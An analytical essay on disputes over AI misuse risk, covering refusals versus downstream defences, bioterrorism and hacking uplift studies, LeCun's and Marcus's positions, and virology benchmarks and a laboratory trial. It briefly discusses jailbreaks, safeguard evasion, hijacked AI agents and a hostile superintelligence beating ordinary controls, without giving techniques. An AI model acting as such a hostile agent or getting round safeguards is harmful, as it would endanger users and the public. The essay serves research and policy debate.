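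However, the trade-off between strictness and usefulness isn't fixed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced switches to a less capable model on biology questions by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results had triggered many of those switches. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* calls the change "a careful bet". FAR.AI had published its results nine days earlier, so we can't tell from them whether the looser filters are equally hard to get around.

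### Whether downstream defences are good enough

Even if refusals were useless, downstream defences could still be inadequate. Phishing is a favourable example for Narayanan and Kapoor because email filters have had a couple of decades to improve and a missed email is usually survivable. Companies that screen orders for dangerous DNA get far less practice against real attackers, and a single miss could contribute to a catastrophe.

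Disinformation has no obvious filter. The 2024 post cites research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore use a model to summarise real news stories accurately, and add the misleading context separately. Neither preventing the model from writing falsehoods nor checking facts downstream would stop this. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest detecting and labelling bot accounts, which would help only if the propagandist used bots.

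Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". Now that anyone can generate a realistic video, for example, everybody has to find new ways of deciding what to believe. They think that developers, who profit from the beneficial uses, are morally obliged to bear some of these costs, but they see no legal way to compel them to.

Downstream defense still depends on someone examining the models closely, because defenders need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore like red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, to serve as an early warning. They see no point in asking whether people can misuse a model, because they think the answer is always yes. They would prefer outsiders to do the testing, since a company that built the best hacking system it could might have to admit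 that it was knowingly releasing something dangerous.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "primary". Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to keep refusals, which they think can at least slow down casual attackers. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to their post, Cullen (2024) agrees that some protections belong in the wider system but objects to blanket statements about where they should go. Anthropic (2026) asks governments both to impose duties on developers and to invest in society's resilience. The case-by-case view fits the examples best. The main defence against phishing should probably be downstream. For help with enhancing a pathogen, it makes more sense to combine strict refusals with access for approved researchers and screening of DNA orders.

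### "Not an AI risk"

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of bioweapons is real and that bioterrorists will probably find some use for LLMs. But they deny that this makes bioterrorism "an AI risk". They compare AI with the internet, where anyone can already find information about bioweapons, and point out that nobody blames the internet for bioterrorism. They add that existing defences, such as restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against terrorists who use AI.

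Calling a harm a bioterrorism problem rather than an AI problem doesn't change its size. Suppose bioterrorists would kill an average of 1,000 people per decade without AI and 1,500 with it. AI would add 500 deaths whichever label we used. Comparing AI with the internet doesn't reduce that number either. If search engines had also added 500 deaths, that would be a reason to worry about search engines too.

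The claim that the information is already online is more substantial, because it implies that a model adds little risk by providing it. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to hacking. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but it would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

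But it is hard to settle the matter by pointing to information on the internet if, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, the difficult parts of bioterrorism are laboratory work and getting materials. What matters then is whether AI helps with those, and they grant in their 2024 post that it might. They make the same criticism there of an early OpenAI study, which compared people who looked for information with a language model to people who used only the internet. They approved of the comparison but said the real question was whether AI could help an attacker get a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

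An existing defence may still work but be less effective than before. If screening stops 95% of dangerous orders, doubling the number of competent attempts doubles the number that succeed. Attackers might also use AI to find suppliers who don't screen.

Whether bioterrorism is called an AI risk affects policy. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that if governments treat it as an AI problem, they will concentrate on AI models and keep underinvesting in pandemic prevention, as they have for a long time. The pair would be pleased if fear of AI made governments take pandemics more seriously. Their worry is reasonable, but an AI company told that bioterrorism is not an AI risk might wrongly conclude that it has no particular responsibility to prevent it.

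### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group replies to the argument about phishing with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which your adversary is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or not Mossad. If it's not Mossad, a good password and some caution about strange emails will probably be enough, but if it is, nothing you can do will save you.

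The group argues that ordinary cybersecurity works only because defenders can rely on some convenient assumptions. They know that certain things, such as their spam filters, are on their side. Their enemies will spend less on attacks than a state would. Hackers may escape justice for a while, but they can't overthrow the legal order that protects defenders. A hostile superintelligence would violate all of these assumptions, so the group thinks it wiser to make sure that AI systems don't become enemies in the first place.

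Most of this reply depends on superintelligence. The group agrees that if AI remained as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, ordinary controls "might work indefinitely". In the joint Asterisk article, both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI, although, according to a footnote, the *AI 2027* forecasters think it might stop being normal somewhat earlier. The group's solution wouldn't stop human attackers either, because an AI system that faithfully serves its user may greatly help a user who wants to harm other people.

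The assumption about resources matters most for misuse, and it could be wrong even without superintelligence. Schools and small hospitals have been fairly safe from the best hackers because those hackers' time is expensive and there are more valuable targets. If AI makes their skills cheap, a small gang could study each school's network as carefully as an intelligence service studies a foreign ministry. The gang would still be much weaker than Mossad, which also has spies, money and a government behind it, but it could still break into a school that relies on good passwords. Whether the school can also use AI to defend itself is a question about the offence-defence balance.

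The other assumptions don't depend entirely on superintelligence either. An attacker who hijacks a company's AI agent turns a trusted tool against its owner, and hackers who work for a government are often already out of reach of the victim's police. The reply therefore has some force when the attackers are skilled people using AI, but it doesn't restore the case for relying on refusals. The strongest attackers are the most likely to steal a model's weights or train their own model, which would let them avoid refusals.

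### Military AI and the harms that rank higher

When discussing arms races, Narayanan and Kapoor say that civilian AI is more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons. They agree that military AI is "an area of concern" but otherwise leave it out of the essay. They don't entirely exclude state hacking, since they list cyberwarfare among their worries.

This limit is sensible for an essay that already covers a great deal, but it matters for any estimate of how much harm people could do with AI. Governments have more money, weapons and trained staff than any terrorist, and the essay's recommended defences wouldn't be much use against an army. The issue is also becoming more pressing. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety noted reports that the Pentagon had revised its military targeting principles in a way that might allow AI to make critical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's relative calm about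 AI catastrophes should therefore not be taken as a judgement about war.

Narayanan and Kapoor list many systemic risks, including mass surveillance, concentration of power, democratic backsliding, inequality and job losses, and say that these are "far more important" than catastrophic risks if AI is normal technology. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between a sudden AI takeover and a gradual accumulation of damage, and they say their emphasis has shifted roughly from the sudden kind of risk to the gradual kind. But Kasirzadeh's gradual scenario relies largely on cyberattackers and other malicious people, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about "the current path of capitalism". They think such risks are serious but unlikely to be existential.

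Only some of these harms are misuse. A government that uses AI to track down dissidents means to harm them, while a company that replaces its translators with software usually wants to save money. Government surveillance is also difficult for downstream defences to stop, because the courts and police who would normally protect people from a criminal may be working for the government. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening the free press and other democratic institutions, and keeping power from being concentrated, partly by making AI widely available.

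They rank systemic risks higher because these "arise from people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests". That is equally true of terrorism, which they elsewhere group with undermining democracy. This reason may explain why they rank surveillance above a rogue AI, but not why they rank it above an engineered pandemic. To justify that, they would need to argue that the pandemic is less likely or would do less harm, and since they reject probability estimates for AI risk, they offer no figures for either.

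## How deep-learning skeptics divide over misuse

Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about large language models but disagrees with him about whether they help attackers much. Marcus thinks criminals and terrorists could do a lot of damage with these models, while LeCun thinks people who worry about this are mostly exaggerating. Narayanan and Kapoor address a different question, which is where society should put its defences.

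### Marcus's argument about access

In his 2023 post, Marcus gave the name "MAI risk" to the danger from "mediocre AI", meaning AI that is unreliable but widely used and well connected to the outside world. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. How much harm people can do depends less on their intelligence than on their power, which often comes down to access.
2. Companies are giving LLMs more and more access to other software and to human beings.
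3. Criminals have noticed LLMs.
4. Therefore, LLMs could do serious harm in the wrong hands without being very intelligent.

For the first premise, he points out that people who weren't geniuses have caused all kinds of problems throughout history. For the second, he mentions the start-up Adept.AI, which had just raised $350 million to connect language models to practically any software. OpenAI had also reported that a model could trick a person into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. For the third, he cites a report in which Europol, the European Union's police agency, expected LLMs to make phishing faster and more convincing and thought they might help people look into terrorist financing.

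The argument covers two different dangers. One is unreliable software that companies have connected to everything, which is mainly an accident risk. The other is misuse, where the risk depends on whether AI gives criminals access they didn't already have. The idiot with the nuclear codes is dangerous because of the codes, and a chatbot can't supply those, nor can it give a terrorist a laboratory. So the premise that access matters more than intelligence could just as easily support LeCun's view.

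Marcus's argument works best when AI can gain access itself, such as by talking an employee into revealing a password or by breaking into a network. It has held up well for fraud and hacking. For biological weapons, it also requires that attackers lack knowledge and that models can provide it.

Marcus said nobody had any idea how likely these disasters were, only that the probability wasn't zero. That is a weak reason to act, since almost nothing has a probability of zero. He gave a better reason when a Google researcher wanted the risks ranked. Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, he argued, and car accidents kill fewer than either, but nobody concludes that we should ignore sepsis or repeal seat-belt laws. Marcus therefore doesn't need to show that misuse is the biggest danger from AI, or worse than the harms AI already does.

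### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4

Marcus found some evidence for the extra premise in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an experiment with 100 people. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet.

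Everyone then did five written tasks, which took most people about three hours and involved no laboratory work. Each task covered one stage in making a biological weapon: choosing an agent, acquiring it, producing enough of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

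| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that answers dangerous questions | Standard version with safeguards |
| Conversations that included a refusal | About 1% | About 10% |
| Average gain in accuracy (10-point scale) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Average gain in completeness (10-point scale) | 0.82 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 didn't save people time or make their answers more original. OpenAI concluded that it provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and reported that none of the differences were statistically significant.

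### Marcus's statistical objection

Marcus argued in another post that the experiment should leave people more worried. He objected mainly to the Bonferroni correction. Someone who runs 20 tests on random noise should expect about one to look significant at the usual 5% level, so the correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. OpenAI tested five measures on each of five tasks for two groups, making 50 tests. Correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.1%, which is very hard to reach with 25 people in each condition.

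According to Marcus, this correction is meant for fishing expeditions, in which researchers test many hypotheses and report whichever one happens to work. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate, and a single test of total accuracy would have answered it. OpenAI admits in a footnote that the difference would have been significant with that test. Marcus assumed this was an honest mistake. He also pointed out that failing to find a significant effect in a small sample doesn't prove there is no effect.

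Marcus is mostly right about the Bonferroni correction. It reduces false alarms, but a company that wants to know whether its product helps terrorists should worry at least as much about missing a real effect. OpenAI's own discussion section also warns that false negatives could do far more harm than false positives. One could still object that OpenAI measured five things, and that the correction is supposed to prevent researchers from singling out one of them, here accuracy, after seeing the results. Marcus's proposal for a larger study of experts, with a single test registered in advance, would address this objection.

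Some of Marcus's other statistics are weaker. Four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's threshold of 8 out of 10 on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it, and he suggests that GPT-4 may have made experts four times as likely to succeed. But if GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to succeed anyway, at least four of those five would end up in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus also chose this task from the five tasks after seeing the results, and the correction is meant to account for that kind of selection.

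He also says that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and that five coin flips would all come up tails only one time in 32. The comparison is fair only if the tasks were independent, but the same people did all of them. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would probably have done better on every task.

Marcus concluded that GPT-4 helps experts and that non-experts aren't so much of a worry. However, the experts in OpenAI's study had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the non-experts, who were students, spent some of their time trying to get around their version's safeguards. We can't tell how much of the experts' larger gain came from their expertise and how much from having a model that would answer. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from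 comparing the groups.

No one knows what a gain of 0.88 points would mean in practice, either. Marcus reasonably points out that real attackers could work in a group for months and learn from their mistakes, while the participants worked alone for an afternoon. But attackers without GPT-4 could also spend those months finding the same information with a search engine. More time would make attackers more dangerous with or without GPT-4, but it wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between them.

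His most important argument doesn't depend on the statistics. If GPT-4 helped even one malicious expert make a pathogen as deadly as covid-19, the harm would be enormous, and we could conclude nothing about GPT-5 from a reassuring result for GPT-4. He thinks LLMs are mediocre, yet he was accusing the company that makes them of underestimating what they could do for a terrorist. These opinions are compatible because an expert can catch many of a chatbot's mistakes, so even an unreliable model may be useful to one.

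Others found the same numbers reassuring. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the additional risk "negligible" and welcomed the study as a counter to alarm. That goes well beyond the evidence. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought even OpenAI's more cautious conclusion might be an overstatement. According to slides on the California State Assembly's website, the uplift was arguably small in early 2024, but OpenAI has since raised its rating of the biological risk to "moderate". Marcus was therefore right not to treat the GPT-4 result as permanent, though in at least one later laboratory trial, described in *Bio hazards*, people with chatbots did no better than people with only the internet.

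### LeCun's claim that models add little to a search engine

A few days before OpenAI published its study, LeCun told TIME that current AI systems didn't make it any easier for people to find recipes for bioweapons, citing a report by the RAND Corporation, a think tank. He said that models learn from public data and can't invent anything, so whatever they output about bioweapons, "you can get it from Google".

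OpenAI also found that a great deal of dangerous information was easy to find online. A model may still add something, though. Most of what a tutor teaches is in the textbook, but people pay for tutors because a tutor can answer questions and notice what the student has misunderstood. In OpenAI's experiment, people who had the internet but not GPT-4 scored slightly lower on average than those with GPT-4.

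When LeCun describes the benefits of AI, he treats better access to public knowledge as making a huge difference. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told the VivaTech conference in 2026 that LLMs, like the printing press, spread knowledge rather than generate it, and he credited the press with mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. If a technology can do all that by spreading existing knowledge, it can presumably help a few terrorists as well. LeCun could correctly reply that honest people far outnumber terrorists, but he would then be arguing that the benefits outweigh the harms, not that the model adds nothing beyond Google.

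LeCun has since narrowed the claim that models can't invent anything by making an exception for mathematics and software. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a speech he gave at the United Nations, in which he said that LLMs can "invent new things a little bit" in those two areas. In the same speech he called the dangers of AI for cybersecurity and bioweapons "very widely overstated", but he didn't explain why his exception for software shouldn't change his opinion about hacking. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) mentions a 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos found in the operating system OpenBSD. Since nobody had noticed the flaw before, the model couldn't have copied it from the internet.

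LeCun says that coding and mathematics are special because a computer can check whether a new program or theorem is correct. Checking a new pathogen requires experiments. So his original argument still has some force against fears of AI-designed bioweapons, but very little against fears of AI-assisted hacking.

### What else an attacker needs

An attacker might get all the necessary information from a chatbot and still be unable to carry out the attack. LeCun has made an argument of this kind about computing power. According to Business Insider India, he said in December 2023 that to exploit open-source AI, terrorists or criminals would need money, talent and 2,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI, in a place where nobody could detect them.

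This argument sounds right for a terrorist group that wants to train its own large model. But a group can instead download a model that Meta has already trained, and running it or removing its safeguards takes far fewer chips than training one. So the argument gives us little reassurance about models that companies have already released.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, makes a more careful argument about the other things a bioterrorist needs. Like LeCun, he isn't worried about misaligned AI. *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023) describes how he gave GPT-4 a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans cause most of them. GPT-4 never called the function, however he phrased the request, and chose options such as a publicity campaign instead. Ng considers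 deliberate misuse the main doomsday risk that deserves more study.

Ng doubts that AI would have a large effect on a biological attack, and appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a tool makes a fraction *f* of a job *s* times faster, the remaining effort is (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of the original. A tool that helps with only 10% of the job therefore leaves at least 90% of the effort, however good it is. Planning is only one part of a biological attack. The attacker also has to experiment, manufacture the weapon and release it.

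This is a good argument about how much time AI could save, but most would-be bioterrorists fail because they get stuck, not because they run out of time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through the step that AI helps with and a 20% chance of getting through all the others, so the overall chance of success is 2%. If AI raises the first chance to 50%, the overall chance rises fivefold to 10%, even if the attacker still does 90% of the work.

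Ng's conclusion could still hold despite this objection if the other steps are hard enough. If the attacker had only a 0.1% chance of getting through them, the same help would raise the overall chance from 0.01% to 0.05%. How much AI adds to the risk depends on which steps stop people and whether AI helps with those. In 2023 Ng had seen no evidence that AI had a huge effect on the whole process, and his 10% figure was an illustration rather than a measurement.

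The dispute with Ng is about how likely a catastrophe is. In his written statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum, he called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped", but he doesn't deny that a biological attack would be terrible. He also supports stricter safety and customer screening by companies that manufacture biological organisms, and would consider keeping classified or otherwise hard-to-find information out of training data. Many people who are much more worried than he is would want the same measures.

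### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun's third argument is that defenders will have better AI than attackers. He told TIME that developers should release AI as widely as possible, so that it progresses as fast as possible and "the bad guys always trail behind". If somebody deliberately builds a dangerous AI, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI", and the smarter, better AI will take down the other, as the police or the army would.

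Openness doesn't obviously keep the bad guys behind, because they can download an open model on the day it comes out. If defenders have an advantage, it must come from something else, such as more money, people or computers. Keeping a model closed could even give defenders a head start. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos, which it initially gave to only about 50 organisations, according to Schneier. LeCun might answer that thousands of volunteers will find ways to use an open model for defence that no company would think of. That is possible, but his claim would then depend on a prediction about how quickly defenders will act and would not follow from openness alone.

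The interviewer also objected that police have a monopoly on the use of force, which they would lose if everyone had powerful AI. LeCun replied that anyone in the United States can buy a gun. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That answer rather undermines his comparison, because American police are better armed than almost any criminal, and murderers still kill a lot of people before the police arrive.

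Good AI can also help only if there is something it can do in time. A security program can block malicious software or repair the flaw it exploits. If a virus is already spreading among people, AI might help to develop a vaccine, but it can't take the virus out of circulation. LeCun's argument about good AI is therefore much more plausible for hacking than for pandemics, whereas his argument that models can't invent anything is more plausible for pandemics.

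French Tech Journal reports that at VivaTech he brushed off doomsday security scenarios by saying that email brought spam and scams, and that we fixed those too. We did get much better at filtering spam, but scams are still a large business, and criminals now use AI to write them. Email better supports the weaker claim that people learned to live with a risk than the claim that they fixed it.

His views on regulation create another difficulty. CFA Institute (2026) reports that he wants governments to regulate the deployment of AI, not research and development. This makes sense when a hospital buys a faulty diagnostic tool, but in a case of misuse, the person deploying the AI is a criminal who was going to break the law anyway. Deployment rules could still catch companies that host models for criminals.

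### LeCun's priorities

LeCun also makes an argument that doesn't depend on misuse being rare. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and thinks it would be terrible for culture and democracy if a few companies controlled those assistants. He has defended openness for years, including in his 2023 testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, quoted in NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*.

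LeCun doesn't claim that openness is free of risk. Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative* reports that he acknowledged a risk of abuse when Meta released its model Llama 2. In 2023 he told TIME that nobody had seen massive misuse of open models for disinformation, cyberattacks or lethal pathogens, and compared such scenarios to the plans of James Bond villains. He also said that the benefits of the printing press and the internet were so overwhelming that we might want to live with the risks. When the US government blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quoted him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

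Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the risks are. LeCun accepts this in principle, since he told TIME that there isn't really a trade-off for people who believe the risk is existential. But he discussed only misinformation and extinction, not the harms in between. Having open models and slightly more misinformation may well be better than having three companies control what people read. It is much less clear that openness would be worth an extra pandemic that killed ten million people. To defend openness in that case, LeCun would have to say how likely such a pandemic was, or show that restricting models wouldn't prevent it.

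He often attributes other people's worries to their mistakes or motives instead. In a post that NonZero Newsletter quotes, he wrote that people were worked up about AI risk only because of the myth of a "hard take-off", in which a superintelligent system dooms humanity as soon as someone turns it on. The newsletter replied that some opponents of open models worry about more ordinary disasters.

After Anthropic reported a largely automated espionage campaign in November 2025, LeCun told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", and that they were using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. The report did have weaknesses. A security consultant quoted by The Stack complained that it contained no indicators of compromise,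 the technical traces that help other defenders recognise an attack. That is a better criticism than LeCun's, because a company can want regulation that hurts its competitors and still be telling the truth about an attack. LeCun also had interests of his own, since he was working for Meta, which gave its models away, and he had admitted to TIME in 2023 that his job coloured his opinions to some extent.

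Marcus also distrusts talk of doom and worries about concentrated power. In September 2026, he complained that warnings of extinction had brought AI companies billions of dollars from investors and made them dangerously powerful. LeCun, by contrast, told Forlini that such warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". They also disagree about policy. LeCun would counter concentrated power by giving everyone the models, while Marcus wants governments to control the companies. In his post on the OpenAI study, Marcus said nobody yet knew whether open models without guardrails were more useful to bad actors.

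### Which doubts have lasted, and who has changed their mind

In January 2024, LeCun told TIME that LLMs couldn't really reason or plan anything beyond what they had been trained on. Whether or not LLMs can reason, agents built from them have since carried out attacks on real companies that took many steps. By January 2026 LeCun was making a different criticism, quoted by CFA Institute, that agents can't predict the consequences of their actions and that this is a very bad way of designing systems. He may be right, but a criminal might not mind some unexpected damage to a victim's computers.

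LeCun's doubts about AI's abilities in the physical world have held up better, since a bioterrorist still needs someone to do the laboratory work. Marcus's doubts about AI's reliability were never a strong reason to worry less about misuse, and he never presented them as one.

LeCun doesn't seem to have become more worried, but his claims have weakened. In 2024 he said that AI didn't make it any easier to find recipes for bioweapons, and in 2026 he said only that the dangers weren't nearly as bad as some people claimed. He had also told TIME that "future systems are a different story". In April 2026 he dismissed the fuss about Claude Mythos as "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX. In October he told Forlini that incidents like the hacking of Hugging Face were "totally preventable", which may be true but doesn't address misuse by criminals, who wouldn't be trying to prevent them.

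Other skeptics also thought people were overreacting to Mythos, but they drew different conclusions. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that AI had been finding software flaws for years, which is a reason to doubt that the danger suddenly increased, but not that it exists. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, also called the model a proof of concept that showed the need for better regulation. By October, according to Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, he was warning that AI would cost lives and that letting companies police themselves wasn't enough. He held the same opinion in 2023, but expressed it less urgently.

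Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds about hacking more than either of them did. They could still keep most of their argument because it had never relied on LLMs staying limited. LeCun has already accepted that LLMs can do new things in software. If he also accepted that this makes hackers more dangerous, he could still argue for open models, but he would have to argue that their benefits outweigh the harm from additional attacks.

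## Whether AI adds to what biological attackers could already do

People who doubt that AI will help bioterrorists much usually combine LeCun's argument that the information is already online with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that materials and laboratory work are the hard part. They conclude that AI adds little risk because it mainly supplies information, while an attacker also needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skills that people learn by doing and can't easily get from written instructions.

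Unlike doubts about agency, this argument could support a low estimate of misuse. But it could be wrong if a chatbot makes public information much easier to use or supplies some of the tacit knowledge, or if some attackers already have the skill and equipment and lack only the information.

### The evidence in 2024

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and 11 colleagues, including Kapoor, describe a biological attack as a series of stages. It starts with an intention and an idea, continues through a pathogen's genetic data to a live organism, and ends with the organism's release. Information helps mainly in the early stages. They cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials for the later stages.

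Peppin and colleagues found four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. In the most alarming, three small groups of students without scientific training got a worrying amount of help from chatbots, but the study had no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND Corporation study of 45 people did have one, and its groups with a language model didn't produce significantly better plans. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full details. The fourth study was OpenAI's GPT-4 experiment, whose statistics Marcus criticised. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but thought it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that later ones would.

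That was a fair reading of thin evidence. But all four studies covered only information and planning, so none tested the claim that laboratory work would stop most people even if they had a chatbot's help. Peppin and colleagues said they knew of no study connecting access to information with the later stages of an attack. Since then, researchers have tested what models know about laboratory work and whether they help beginners do it. The results at first seem to contradict each other.

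### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, uses the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge of virology, especially how to work out why an experiment failed. The test has 322 questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and then lists four to ten statements. The test-taker earns the point only by picking every true statement and no false ones. Epoch AI, a research group, says the questions often rely explicitly on tacit knowledge and that their writers meant the answers to be impossible to look up.

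| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of 36 virology experts | 22.1% |
| Expert at the 78th percentile | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 55.8% in OpenAI's test, 57.8% in SecureBio's |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than all the experts, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. Differences of a few points between the recent models don't mean much, partly because testers treat refusals differently. SecureBio left out the questions that Astra refused to answer, while OpenAI's figure would rise to 63.1% if refusals counted as correct.

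All-or-nothing marking makes the experts look worse than they are. Suppose a question has six statements and somebody judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. They will get the whole question right only 0.78^6 of the time, or about 23%. Somebody who judges each statement correctly 91% of the time will get about 57%. So the models might be making 9 mistakes per 100 statements while the experts make 22. That is still a big advantage, but less startling than a score more than twice as high.

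When models did worse than experts on such tests, companies could use the results to rule out danger. A high score is much harder to interpret. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test measures knowledge relevant to risk rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material.

Models don't beat experts at everything, either. OpenAI also gave Astra open-ended questions about errors in commonly published laboratory procedures. Astra scored 41%, or 45% counting refusals as correct, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54%. Astra did better than an expert at that percentile on similar questions about unpublished procedures that scientists had used, scoring 48% compared with 36%.

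### The Active Site trial

The research organisation Active Site tested whether this sort of knowledge helps beginners do real laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and the other 76 to use only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

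For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received only safety training and a short course on using language models. They were given a list of goals and had to work out for themselves how to achieve them and which supplies to request.

The five tasks together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a harmless kind used in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

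This result surprised many experts, but it is less informative than it looks because so few people in either group succeeded. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that if language models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

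Some results suggested that the models helped a little. In the language-model group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The language-model group also did it about six days sooner. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance and ran it because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. My best guess is that the models gave beginners modest help, and the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect under these conditions.

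The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. They had no safety filters, so filtering doesn't explain the result. But all are now well over a year old, and a repeat with GPT-6 Astra could give a different result.

More than half of the beginners in the trial's group without AI managed to grow cells without a teacher. The researchers had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn sterile technique from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that videos can convey quite a lot of tacit knowledge. This supports the skeptics' claim that AI adds little to what the internet already offers, but it counts against their claim that tacit knowledge keeps beginners out. If the internet already teaches laboratory skills,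 then the risk without AI is higher than people thought, and AI adds less to it.

The trial left out several obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, some tasks were simpler than the real ones, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a single project. The trial therefore didn't measure how much AI would help with getting supplies and equipment, which the skeptics consider just as important as skill.

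### Why models can ace the test without helping beginners much

The Virology Capabilities Test gives models precise questions written by experts, whereas a beginner in the laboratory has to realise that something is wrong, describe it properly, and notice if the model's answer is nonsense. When participants in the trial had to choose pieces of DNA to assemble, the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with language models made their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

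The term "tacit knowledge" also covers two different things. Some of it is knowledge that people usually don't write down, such as an experienced scientist's hunch about why a batch of cells died. A model can learn this if enough of it appears in papers and forums, and test questions can measure it. The rest is skill with the hands and eyes. Someone can know exactly how to keep a sample sterile and still contaminate it. High scores suggest that models have acquired a lot of the unwritten kind, but they are almost no help in predicting whether a user will acquire the physical kind.

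The participants may also have used the models badly. Of those with language models, 40% never uploaded a picture, although pictures can help diagnose a failed experiment. More skilled users might have had more success, but the evidence for this is weak, since people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more successful at growing cells.

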